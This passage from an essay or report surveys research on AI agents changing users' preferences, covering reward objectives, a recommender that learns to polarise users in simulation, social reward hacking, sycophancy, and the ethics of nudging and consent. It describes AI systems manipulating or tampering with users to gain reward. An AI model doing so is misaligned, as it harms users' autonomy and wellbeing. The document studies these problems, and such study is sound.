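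Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a more appealing example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet the two problems are mathematically identical. If both reactions are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can produce both. A developer could add the fact that Bob's theories are false, but that would mean judging his beliefs by something other than his own scores.

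A defender of the total might answer that if normal Bob objected so strongly to conversion, he should have given it a much lower score. But if normal Bob can lower his score to win the argument, converted Bob can raise his, and neither has a reason to stop. The defence also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs.

Another of the paper's examples shows how much depends on that assumption. One version of a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and the other gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but an agent that maximises the total keeps influencing the person, because that maintains the second version, which scores everything higher.

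### Derek and the poetry

An agent could score everything by the preferences the person had at the start. It would then leave normal Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he met the agent, it would keep him one, and if he drifted away by chance, it would pull him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not solve this, because the converted Bob would say he wanted to stay as he was.

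Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. The paper adapts an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. An agent that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points a step by his own later judgement. The agent would do this without aiming to change his preferences, which change as a side effect of giving him what he asked for.

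Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a case in which each one goes wrong.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Intuition behind it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each version of the person, for the steps they live through | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | People judge best in hindsight | Gives the agent a free hand to change the person who will judge it |
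| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | If later changes don't count, the agent has no reason to cause them | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions that would have existed without the agent | People should be free to change on their own | Gives up on improving on that natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each version in turn, but the agent must leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | With influence ruled out, present preferences are a safe guide | Can leave the agent almost nothing to do |
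| Myopic reward | The present person, for the next step only | An agent that ignores the future can't exploit it | Still allows quick forms of influence, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version, perhaps an idealised one | Some preferences are the right ones | Someone has to choose, and serving that version may still change it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Influence is acceptable if every version prefers the result to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

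The last objective is the paper's own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable version of the person scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among these policies, the agent picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The agent may encourage either career, because every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. But it must not nudge Diana off the couch, because the tired version of her objects to being nudged.

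A developer who tests an objective on only one case could easily choose one that fails in another. For example, optimizing real-time reward converts Bob but lets Derek avoid an unhappy life, while optimizing initial reward protects the normal Bob but harms Derek.

Developers may already be choosing one of these objectives without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because people click based on what they want at the time. Training a language model on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The same training looks myopic if each whole reply counts as one step. Carroll and colleagues state the simplifying assumptions behind these comparisons, which are more useful as warnings about what to look for than as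 descriptions of any product.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Bob was safe from an agent that planned only two steps ahead, which suggests that short-sighted agents may be safer. A theorem in the paper partly supports this. It assumes a simplified world without chance events, in which a person can have two sets of preferences and the agent can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. Suppose that, under some policy, the changed person would give a higher long-run average reward per step than the unchanged person would give under any policy that never causes the switch. Then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the switch.

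The proof works because changing someone loses the agent a limited number of points but gains it points at every later step, so even a tiny gain eventually adds up to more than the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets 10 points a day from the unchanged person, scores −100 on the day it makes the change, and gets 11 points a day from then on. Any agent that plans at least 112 days ahead, which is less than four months, then scores higher by changing the person.

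A short horizon prevents this, but it also keeps the agent from accounting for later harm. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations earn less. An agent that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will mostly show real news. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. Planning ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, though. If the end of the interaction is known in advance, the agent's best strategy is to show news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, because the user's disillusionment can no longer reduce its reward.

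Changing how far ahead an agent plans can therefore replace one kind of influence with another. An agent that plans further ahead might stop using clickbait but learn to build habits in users, which increases its reward only after many steps.

No single planning horizon separates safe agents from unsafe ones, even when only one kind of influence is possible. In one constructed case, an agent earns 1 point a step from a person it leaves unchanged. If it changes the person, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, then 8, and so on downwards. Influencing the person is the best policy for an agent that plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not for one that plans fewer or more steps.

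It can also be difficult to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It chooses only one video at a time, but each prediction includes what the user will do afterwards. If the company repeatedly deploys it, collects new data and retrains the predictor, the choices should approach those of a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove this for accurate predictions and stable conditions, and note that real recommenders may have neither.

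### A recommender that learns to polarise

In all these examples, the researchers worked out the best policy themselves. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a policy by trial and error. The paper defines *user tampering* as a recommender changing a person's opinions or interests to gain more engagement later. An algorithm *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy differs anywhere from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect what people want. This definition helps because we can apply it without assuming anything about the system's intentions or judging which opinions are good.

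Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offered a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They modelled five users, each with a different probability of clicking on articles from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Articles from the opposing side raised users' probability of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies suggesting that a lot of opposing content can polarise people.

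With both left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Once this had pushed them further left, it could get clicks more reliably by showing them left-wing articles. It learned to gain clicks by tampering with the preferences of every user except the centrist.

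The strategy works because the polarised user clicks much more often. Showing the strongly left-wing user left-wing articles from the start would get about 12 clicks in 30 recommendations. If right-wing articles raised that user's click rate to 0.75, the recommender could show as many as 16 of them and still get slightly more clicks overall.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation and describe it as greatly simplified, so the result can't show how real readers react to opposing views. They also chose a simple learning method because it provably approaches the best policy, which larger commercial systems may not do. The simulation does show that a recommender can learn to polarise people without being told to, if it is rewarded for clicks and polarising people increases clicks.

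Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why remedies for *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function, don't transfer easily to this problem. The recommender's reward function stays as its designers wrote it, while the user, who is part of the environment, changes. Several existing remedies require that the user's hidden preferences leave no trace in what the agent observes, but a recommender needs such traces to learn what to recommend.

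### Evidence from real recommenders

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) found that, for highly partisan users, YouTube's recommendations led to more moderate videos than the users chose themselves. The simulation might lead one to expect the opposite. The study compared programs that followed real users' viewing with programs that switched to following only the site's recommendations. The result held for the next video in the queue and for videos picked at random from the sidebar and the homepage.

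However, this study measured what the site offered, not whether anyone's preferences changed. It also treated the gap between a user's viewing and the recommendations as the user's own preference. Some users may have acquired their tastes partly from earlier recommendations, and comparing the two kinds of program can't reveal that.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that measured attitudes directly. Nearly 9,000 participants used a website that imitated YouTube, and the researchers varied how partisan its recommendations were. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect, which is good evidence against the claim that a short run of slanted videos changes people's politics. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University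 of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about years of use. The researchers also chose the slant themselves, whereas a system that learned from each viewer's responses could adapt to what moved that viewer.

The hostility of political content may matter more than its slant. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain concludes that changing how much ideologically opposed material people see often has little effect, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The expert was commenting on an experiment run during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election, on users whose feeds were already full of politics, and cautions that it measured only short-term effects. If this pattern holds, a recommender could make people dislike their opponents more without changing their views on any policy, and a survey about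 policies would not detect this.

None of this evidence fits the strongest claims about recommenders very well, but it doesn't refute the theory. The theorem applies only when an agent can change what people want, and a company's system may not have that ability or may not have learned to use it.

### Assistants and what their users value

Conversational assistants may have more opportunity to change people's preferences, because people often consult them while deciding what to do. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that discussing a decision with a language model sharply shifted participants' priorities toward values concerned with themselves. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places compatible values next to each other on a circle and conflicting ones opposite. Participants' priorities rotated together around the circle, and this rotation accounted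 for at least 99 per cent of the movement in every group that used a model.

The instructions told the model to leave the recommendation to the participant, and did not name any values or a direction to argue in. The shift faded quickly, much as Bob returns to normal when the agent stops. But a temporary shift can have lasting effects if it happens while someone is deciding whether to leave a job or sell a house, because the values active at the time tend to shape the decision.

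AI assistants can also change how much people want to use them. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. In both experiments, they made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect could have been short-lived. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of a change that builds up over time, because it found that repeated use of a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companions.

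*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with a language model. As the sessions went on, they felt closer to it and volunteered more information, though the study doesn't claim that one caused the other. Several effects were similar in every experimental group, which suggests that repeated use may matter as much as the model version.

An agent may change what people want just by making the alternatives less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect in a study where people completed 12 sessions over three weeks. Someone affected this way might sincerely prefer the assistant to a friend, partly because the assistant had made friends seem like hard work. A company that measured only how well it satisfied current preferences would count this as a success.

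### Elster, Paul and Pettigrew

Philosophers and social scientists were arguing about changing preferences long before anyone built such agents, and some of their answers correspond to objectives in the table. For example, Parfit, the source of the poet example, discussed a theory on which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues treat this theory as roughly equivalent to initial reward.

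Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns *adaptive preferences*, which people form without intending to, typically by ceasing to want what they can't have. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Someone who comes to prefer an assistant because friendship now feels like too much effort may have formed an adaptive preference. It would be different if they had deliberately set out to enjoy their own company, because they would have intended the change.

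Elster's idea counts against final reward and real-time reward, because both treat the fox as fully satisfied. It also raises a problem for objectives that rely on natural shifts, since poverty or a bad marriage can produce adaptive preferences without an agent's influence. A privileged reward based on what the person would want if they had more options probably fits Elster's idea best. But an agent would then have to estimate preferences the person may never have expressed, which gives the agent or its developer much discretion.

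L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people's values and that they can't properly imagine beforehand. Paul argues that people have no ordinary rational basis for deciding whether to have such an experience, since they don't know what it will be like and will judge it by values they don't yet have. Derek may be in this situation if he has never lived as a poet.

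This counts strongly against initial reward, which would leave people with preferences they formed in ignorance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the point to assistants, and warns that an assistant that ties people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they would grow. Paul's argument doesn't show which option in the table should replace initial reward. But in later work with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Paul proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This test is close to final reward and has the same weakness, since a nudge that changes someone's preferences may also secure their approval.

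Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic than Paul about rational choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that people should decide using a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. In the table's terms, this average would be a privileged reward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* observes that a system that learns only from a user's past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In its simulations, tying the system more strongly to past preferences lowered people's overall welfare, though the system could offset some of the loss by quickly updating its picture of those people.

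Choosing the weights is the hard part. If the agent gives normal Bob a weight of w and the conspiracy theorist 1 − w, showing conspiracy theories scores 100 − 200w a step and doing nothing scores 110w − 100. The agent leaves Bob alone only if w is above about 0.65. With equal weights it converts him, because the conspiracy theorist's scores for the two actions differ by 200 points and normal Bob's by only 110. The more passionately someone would hold a new preference, the more weight the old one needs to prevent the change. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsidered the weights at every decision could end up with a plan that contradicts itself.

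Pettigrew also objected that a manipulative nudge could pass Paul and Sunstein's test, and proposed in 2022 that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition to policies with many steps and to every version of the person that the agent could bring about. Of the eight objectives, ParetoUD seems the safest for an assistant that can change what its user wants, provided its developer accepts that the assistant will often have to do nothing. It would rule out soothing Alice into a bad diet, because the Alice who asked for help would object, but it would also stop the trainer from getting Diana off the couch.

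## Benefit and consent as justifications

Most defences of deliberate influence appeal to benefit or consent. Diana could defend her AI trainer's nudges by saying that exercise does her good, or that she hired the trainer to push her when she was tired. An influence can have one of these justifications without the other. A white lie might help someone who never agreed to it, and a lonely person might ask a companion app for attention that leaves them lonelier.

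### Three theories of wellbeing

An appeal to benefit depends on an account of what makes a life go better for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort these accounts into three types, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* calls hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that a person's wellbeing is their balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, so an agent that followed him would try to improve that balance over the user's whole life, not just their mood at the end of a chat. Bentham would condemn false reassurance about a budget if it brought ten minutes of relief and then a week of worry over a bounced payment. But he would not object to a comforting lie that nobody discovered and that did no other harm.

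The encyclopedia describes a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as you like. By Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough, yet many people say they would never choose it. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are higher in quality, so no amount of the oyster's pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. An agent that followed Mill would rank a good novel above any amount of pleasant scrolling. Critics doubt that Mill was still a hedonist, because something other than pleasantness seems to make his higher pleasures better.

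On a *desire theory*, also called a preference satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better when what they want happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. On an *objective list theory*, things such as friendship, knowledge and health can improve a person's life even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them.

Suppose Tom spends every evening with a companion app, enjoys it and has no wish for friends. A hedonist agent would not intervene unless friends would give him more pleasure in the long run. An agent that served his present desires would not intervene even then. An agent that worked from an objective list of goods might encourage him to call his brother. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) argues that this old dispute about well-being underlies the difficulty of deciding which measure a product should optimise.

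The three families are only a rough guide. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes the objective list as an "everything else bin" and argues that "hedonism" covers several different ideas of happiness, including tranquillity, a high balance of pleasure and satisfaction with life. These differences matter when designing a reward, because an agent rewarded for tranquillity would try to calm an excited user, while one rewarded for pleasure might try to make a calm user more excited.

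### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel. While plugged in, you would believe it was really happening. If pleasure is all that matters, you should plug in.

Most people reject the idea. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) tells readers to imagine that they are the last person alive, which rules out a duty to others as the reason for refusing. People still tend to refuse, mainly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

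An agent could build a partial version of the experience machine. It might tell an amateur novelist that her stories are brilliant, write admiring letters from invented readers and hide publishers' rejections. She might be happier for years, but if she wanted to write well and be read, she would have achieved neither. Anyone who would refuse the machine has a similar reason to refuse this agent.

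The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed it by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them that their real life was in a prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he told them only that it was very different from the life they knew, 46 per cent did. Some of the usual refusal to enter the machine may therefore come from attachment to the life people already have. A hedonist can also say that this reluctance shows what people want, not necessarily what is good for them. Still, a preference for the familiar doesn't alone explain why about half of the students in the second case would have given up the life they knew without knowing whether the real one was more pleasant.

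### When the agent also shapes the desires

Desire theories explain the refusal well, because the machine doesn't give people what they want. They face a problem when an agent can change what people want. The agent can then satisfy a user by changing the user's desires to fit the world as it is, which is often easier than providing what the user originally wanted.

When its booking tool failed, the model that Williams and colleagues trained raised doubts about the trip, which came close to changing the user's desire to fit the outcome. If a user lost all desire to go, a simple desire theory would imply that no desire was left unmet. Citing that user's contentment as proof of benefit would be circular, because the agent produced the standard that it then met.

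A desire theorist can choose to count only the desires that people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. This helps with the booking, because the user doesn't know that the tool failed. It helps less when the agent has spent months choosing what information the user sees and influencing how they think about it. A more basic objection, which the Happier Lives Institute also describes, is that desire theories get the explanation backwards, because people want things like friendship on the grounds that they are already valuable.

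An objective list of what is good for people avoids the circularity. If friendship is good for Tom, an agent can't change that by making him stop wanting friends. But someone has to write the list and then decide how far an agent may go to give people the things on it.

### Paternalism and nudging

*Paternalism* is interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Mill opposed most paternalism but allowed one case. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since the man doesn't want to fall in the river. Joel Feinberg later distinguished *soft* paternalism, which interferes only when a choice may not be voluntary or informed, from *hard* paternalism, which overrides voluntary, informed choices.

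A soft paternalist would let an agent delay a payment to a likely fraudster until the user had read a warning. If she instead wanted to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and understood the risk, the agent would have to help or step aside. A hard paternalist might let the agent block that transfer, or exaggerate how often restaurants fail to scare her out of it. The exaggeration may be worse than the block, because she can see a block and argue with it.

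In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended a milder approach, the nudge, which changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. For example, an employer might enrol employees in a pension unless they opt out. A nudge should aim to make people better off by their own judgement. Nudging seems to respect choice, and employers have to choose some pension default anyway.

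Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) replied that leaving every option open isn't enough. A nudge that exploits a flaw in someone's thinking reduces their control over their own deliberation, even if they could have chosen differently. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) questioned the phrase "by their own judgement". They saw no good reason to assume that people have a consistent set of preferences beneath their mistakes that a planner could uncover. If they don't, the planner substitutes his or her own idea of what benefits them.

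Thaler and Sunstein also proposed that governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. This is a good safeguard for a pension scheme, which journalists and unions can examine. It is much weaker for a personal agent, which can give each user a different nudge, see how the user responds and try another the next day. Even a developer who wanted to defend these nudges in public might not know what they were.

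### Teachers and therapists

People sometimes want their minds changed and pay for it. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Farina gives the more everyday example of asking a friend to text you before each morning run so that you feel like going. The text is meant to motivate you, but your friend hasn't manipulated you, because you know why they sent it.

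A student can't approve every change to her thinking in advance, since she would already have to understand the subject. She can still agree to a specific goal, such as learning Spanish, by methods she can ask about. That agreement wouldn't cover a Spanish tutor that also tried to change her political views. She can later find out whether Spanish speakers understand her, and that test doesn't depend on how she feels about the tutor.

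Therapy affects patients deeply, and professional duties make up for some of what they can't foresee. Novakovic (2025), in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?*, explains that a psychologist owes patients a *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to act in their best interests, and answers to a regulator for breaches. Treatment aims to teach patients to handle their problems independently, so a good therapist works toward no longer being needed. An app that earns money from use has a reason to keep people relying on it. Novakovic points to apps that prompt people to return, and some users take these prompts for concern. One user said of a bot, "he checks in on me more than my friends and family do".

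### A standard for long relationships

An agent that someone uses for years may have no set endpoint, such as the end of a lesson. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for such long-term use. *Alignment* usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people give it, and much of the research assumes those goals are fixed beforehand. In a long relationship, the agent affects both what the person wants and how the person judges the agent. *Socioaffective alignment* means aligning the agent with human goals while accounting for how the agent and the person influence each other.

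The corresponding failure is *social reward hacking*, in which an agent uses social cues, such as flattery or a show of hurt, to shape the user's preferences and perceptions so that it earns short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the agent nor the user intends it, because then there is no adversary to guard against.

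They judge a relationship by three needs from a psychological theory of motivation. Each comes with a dilemma.

| Need | What it means | Dilemma for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Being able to master tasks and change one's circumstances | Whether to give help now or let the user struggle and learn |
| Autonomy | Making choices that are authentically one's own | How to advise someone whose preferences the advice keeps reshaping |
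| Relatedness | Belonging and feeling connected to others | How to offer company without replacing other people |

Suppose a shy employee asks an assistant to write every difficult email. Each email goes well and she is grateful, but after a year she can't write one without it. The assistant has succeeded if judged by her approval, but failed if judged by her need for competence. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an agent might add friction, such as asking for her draft first. By the same standard, the relationship-seeking models in the four-week trial produced attachment with little benefit to users.

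The framework raises these dilemmas but does not resolve them. If the employee is about to lose her job over an unanswered complaint, she needs the email more than the practice. The three needs can also conflict. An agent that keeps urging Tom to see his brother supports his need for relatedness but somewhat undermines his autonomy.

A more political objection is that developers would decide what flourishing is. The needs amount to a short objective list, and someone at the company would choose how to measure competence, how much friction is good for people and when a user has too few friends. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to promote flourishing actively, and several of them work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, their paper *Positive Alignment* warns that such a system becomes paternalistic if it pushes users toward hidden values and presents this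 as benevolence.

They answer by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. Some people could choose an agent that only follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development. This is better than a company applying a single idea of the good life to everyone. But the company would still choose the options and set the default, and defaults strongly influence what people choose. The justification also depends on consent, so it works only if users' consent is good enough.

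### What valid consent requires

The usual conditions for consent come from medical and research ethics. The person needs *information* about what they are agreeing to and the *capacity* to understand and weigh it. Their agreement must be *voluntary*, meaning free of pressure and with a reasonable alternative. It must also be *revocable*, so that they can withdraw without penalty.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to keep him calm while he does his taxes. For his consent to justify this, he should know how the assistant will do it, for example by putting good news first, and whether its maker gains from his calm. He should be sober enough to think about what he is agreeing to. His agreement would be less voluntary if his employer required the assistant, or if leaving it meant losing three years of saved conversations. He should also be able to tell it to stop.

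Informing users is harder than it sounds. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) cites a study in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. People form their ideas of how a system works largely from its behaviour, and disclosures or fine print rarely correct those ideas. A user may therefore believe a notice that says "I am an AI" without it much changing how close they feel to the agent.

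Users who withdraw consent and turn an assistant off keep whatever confidence or dependence it gave them. This limit on revocation is peculiar to influence on the mind, since a drug usually leaves the body after someone withdraws from a trial. An agent therefore needs better consent for changes that are likely to last than for using a soothing tone of voice for one evening.

### Influence that works only unnoticed

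Luc Bovens (2009) observed that many nudges work better when people are unaware of them. If an influence stops working once people know about it, nobody can both give informed consent to it and benefit from it. But fewer methods seem to have this problem than one might expect.

George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default already selected. Some people learned about the default before they chose, and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still affected their choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found something similar with real contributions to climate protection. Explaining the default and its purpose did not significantly weaken its effect.

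Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) gave people with irritable bowel syndrome placebo pills, told them the pills were inert, and explained that placebos can help through "mind-body self-healing processes". After three weeks, 59 per cent reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of patients who had the same contact with staff but no pills. The study had only 80 patients, who reported their own symptoms and had volunteered for a study of mind-body treatment. The encouraging explanation probably contributed to the improvement. Even so, the researchers got an effect without deceiving anyone.

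These results remove an excuse for secrecy, that influence works only when it is hidden. An agent can tell the man with the tax return that it will start with the good news because this tends to keep people calm, and it will probably still work. But while disclosure lets people refuse an influence, it doesn't ensure that they can resist it if they keep using the agent. People who knew about the default still followed it, and labelling sycophantic advice as AI-generated did not stop it from swaying people.

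Some useful influences work only if the person doesn't know the details. Patients in an ordinary drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing whether they will, and can find out afterwards. A user could agree that a language tutor will sometimes give her easier exercises to restore her confidence, without telling her when. This seems acceptable if she knows the kind of influence, its purpose and its limits, and can later see a record of when the tutor used it. If she would reject an influence on reading the record, she never really consented to it.

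### Approval from a changed mind

People normally give consent before an influence and approval after it, and companies can easily treat approval as a substitute for consent. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which an assistant judged the morality of people's spending, dating, careers and other habits, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges, and told them what they "should" and "must" do. Users asked it "is this okay", and often adopted its language and commitments as their own standards without independent moral reasoning.

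These users might sincerely approve of the guidance, but they would be judging it by standards the assistant gave them. Someone who learned their standards from a parent or a priest could be in the same position, so a value isn't invalid just because it was learned from someone else.

A more promising test is how the change came about. John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Kirk and colleagues similarly want systems that help users recognise patterns they would not endorse on reflection. An agent could show a user that it had brought up her drinking in 40 of their last 50 conversations, and ask whether she wanted this to continue. It could also stop raising the subject for a month and then ask again.

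This test fails if the agent has also changed how the person reflects. A user who has learned to ask the assistant whether things are okay may also ask it whether the change in them is okay. So an agent should get the person's agreement before it starts a lasting change, and proceed in stages small enough for the person to judge each one. Its maker should look for evidence of benefit other than the person's approval.

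### Terms of service and the Facebook experiment

In practice, most users agree to be influenced by clicking a button. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms that gave the company their first-born child as payment. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93 per cent agreed to them.

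Facebook relied on consent of this kind for the best-known experiment on managing users' emotions. For a week in January 2012, it altered the News Feeds, or lists of friends' posts, of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Each group had a control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

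Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower, or one word in a thousand, and they used slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.07 points fewer negative words and slightly more positive ones. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, about a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call small. The researchers argued that tiny effects matter on a network of that size because they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Because the experiment measured words, some people may have matched their friends' tone without feeling any different.

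The paper said that the study was consistent with the data policy that all users accept when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". As a private company, Facebook was not obliged to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, and Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board need not review an experiment that Facebook ran for its own purposes. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, nevertheless later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully respected informed consent or the chance to opt out. Forbes reported that Facebook added the word "research" to its policy four months after the experiment.

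The consent was very poor by the four conditions. Nobody told users what the company was going to change. The published method required only that participants view Facebook in English, which didn't ensure that they were all adults with normal capacity. Users could avoid the study only by staying off the site, and they couldn't withdraw because they didn't know about it.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and others defended the study, or at least thought the outrage misplaced. Facebook already filtered the News Feed, and nobody knew how the filter affected people's moods. Randomly varying the filter for a week was a way to find out, and it seems odd to object to a company testing a practice while accepting the same practice untested. This is a good argument against singling out the experiment, but it doesn't make the consent any better, and it suggests that the everyday filter needed a justification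 too. Facebook could have asked for volunteers or told participants afterwards, although volunteers might have behaved differently.

An assistant's terms have to cover even more, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will learn to do. They also let the company change the agent. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes a 2023 update to Replika that blocked erotic role play and replaced the underlying model. The change reportedly devastated many users, one of whom compared it to a partner being "lobotomized". Few of them could have pictured this when they signed up. The same article calls for clearer terms and for developers to acknowledge a duty of care to people who become emotionally invested. Such a duty suits the problem better than longer terms would, because it applies to events that neither side foresaw.

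### Alice and the burger

The consent questions so far have mostly been between a user and a company, but *precommitment* can set a user's earlier instructions against her later ones. Suppose that in January Alice gave her assistant the rule about refusing unhealthy food. In March, she tells it to ignore the rule and order a burger.

People have long arranged in advance to restrain their later selves. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In 1978, the economist Thomas Schelling described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves, who have different preferences. Schrage (2026) argues in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* that an agent joins this contest whether or not anyone intends it to. If it obeys the latest instruction, it sides with the user's present self.

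There is some reason to take January Alice's side. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) lists studies that found inconsistent preferences in grocery shopping, charitable giving and film choices. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) followed people who chose their own measures against online distraction. They weakened the measures over time but kept expecting to strengthen them again soon. If Alice says she will resume the diet on Monday, she may believe it and be wrong.

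But people also change their minds for good reasons. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes two situations that can look alike from outside. People who expect to be tempted will value ways to bind themselves, like keeping junk food out of the house, while people who are unsure about the future will value flexibility. Offering both options can reveal which problem someone has. In January, the assistant could have asked Alice whether she wanted a rule she couldn't easily break or a reminder she could dismiss.

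If it didn't ask, the views in this section lead to different replies in March.

| View | What the agent should do at eleven o'clock |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Order the burger if tonight's pleasure outweighs the later discomfort and regret |
| Desire satisfaction | Serve whichever desire she would hold if informed and clear-headed, which may be either |
| Objective goods | Refuse or suggest a healthier meal, unless the list ranks enjoyment or self-direction above this much health |
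| Soft paternalism | Check that she remembers the rule and knows what she is doing, then order |
| Hard paternalism | Refuse, however sure she is |
| Nudging | Show a healthier meal first, but order the burger if she picks it |
| Socioaffective alignment | Support the goal she set without taking over her choice or making her ashamed |
| Consent, as it stands now | Order, because she has withdrawn the January instruction |
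| Consent, as given in January | Refuse, because she asked for exactly this |
| Schrage's charter | Point out the conflict, ask what has changed and keep a record |

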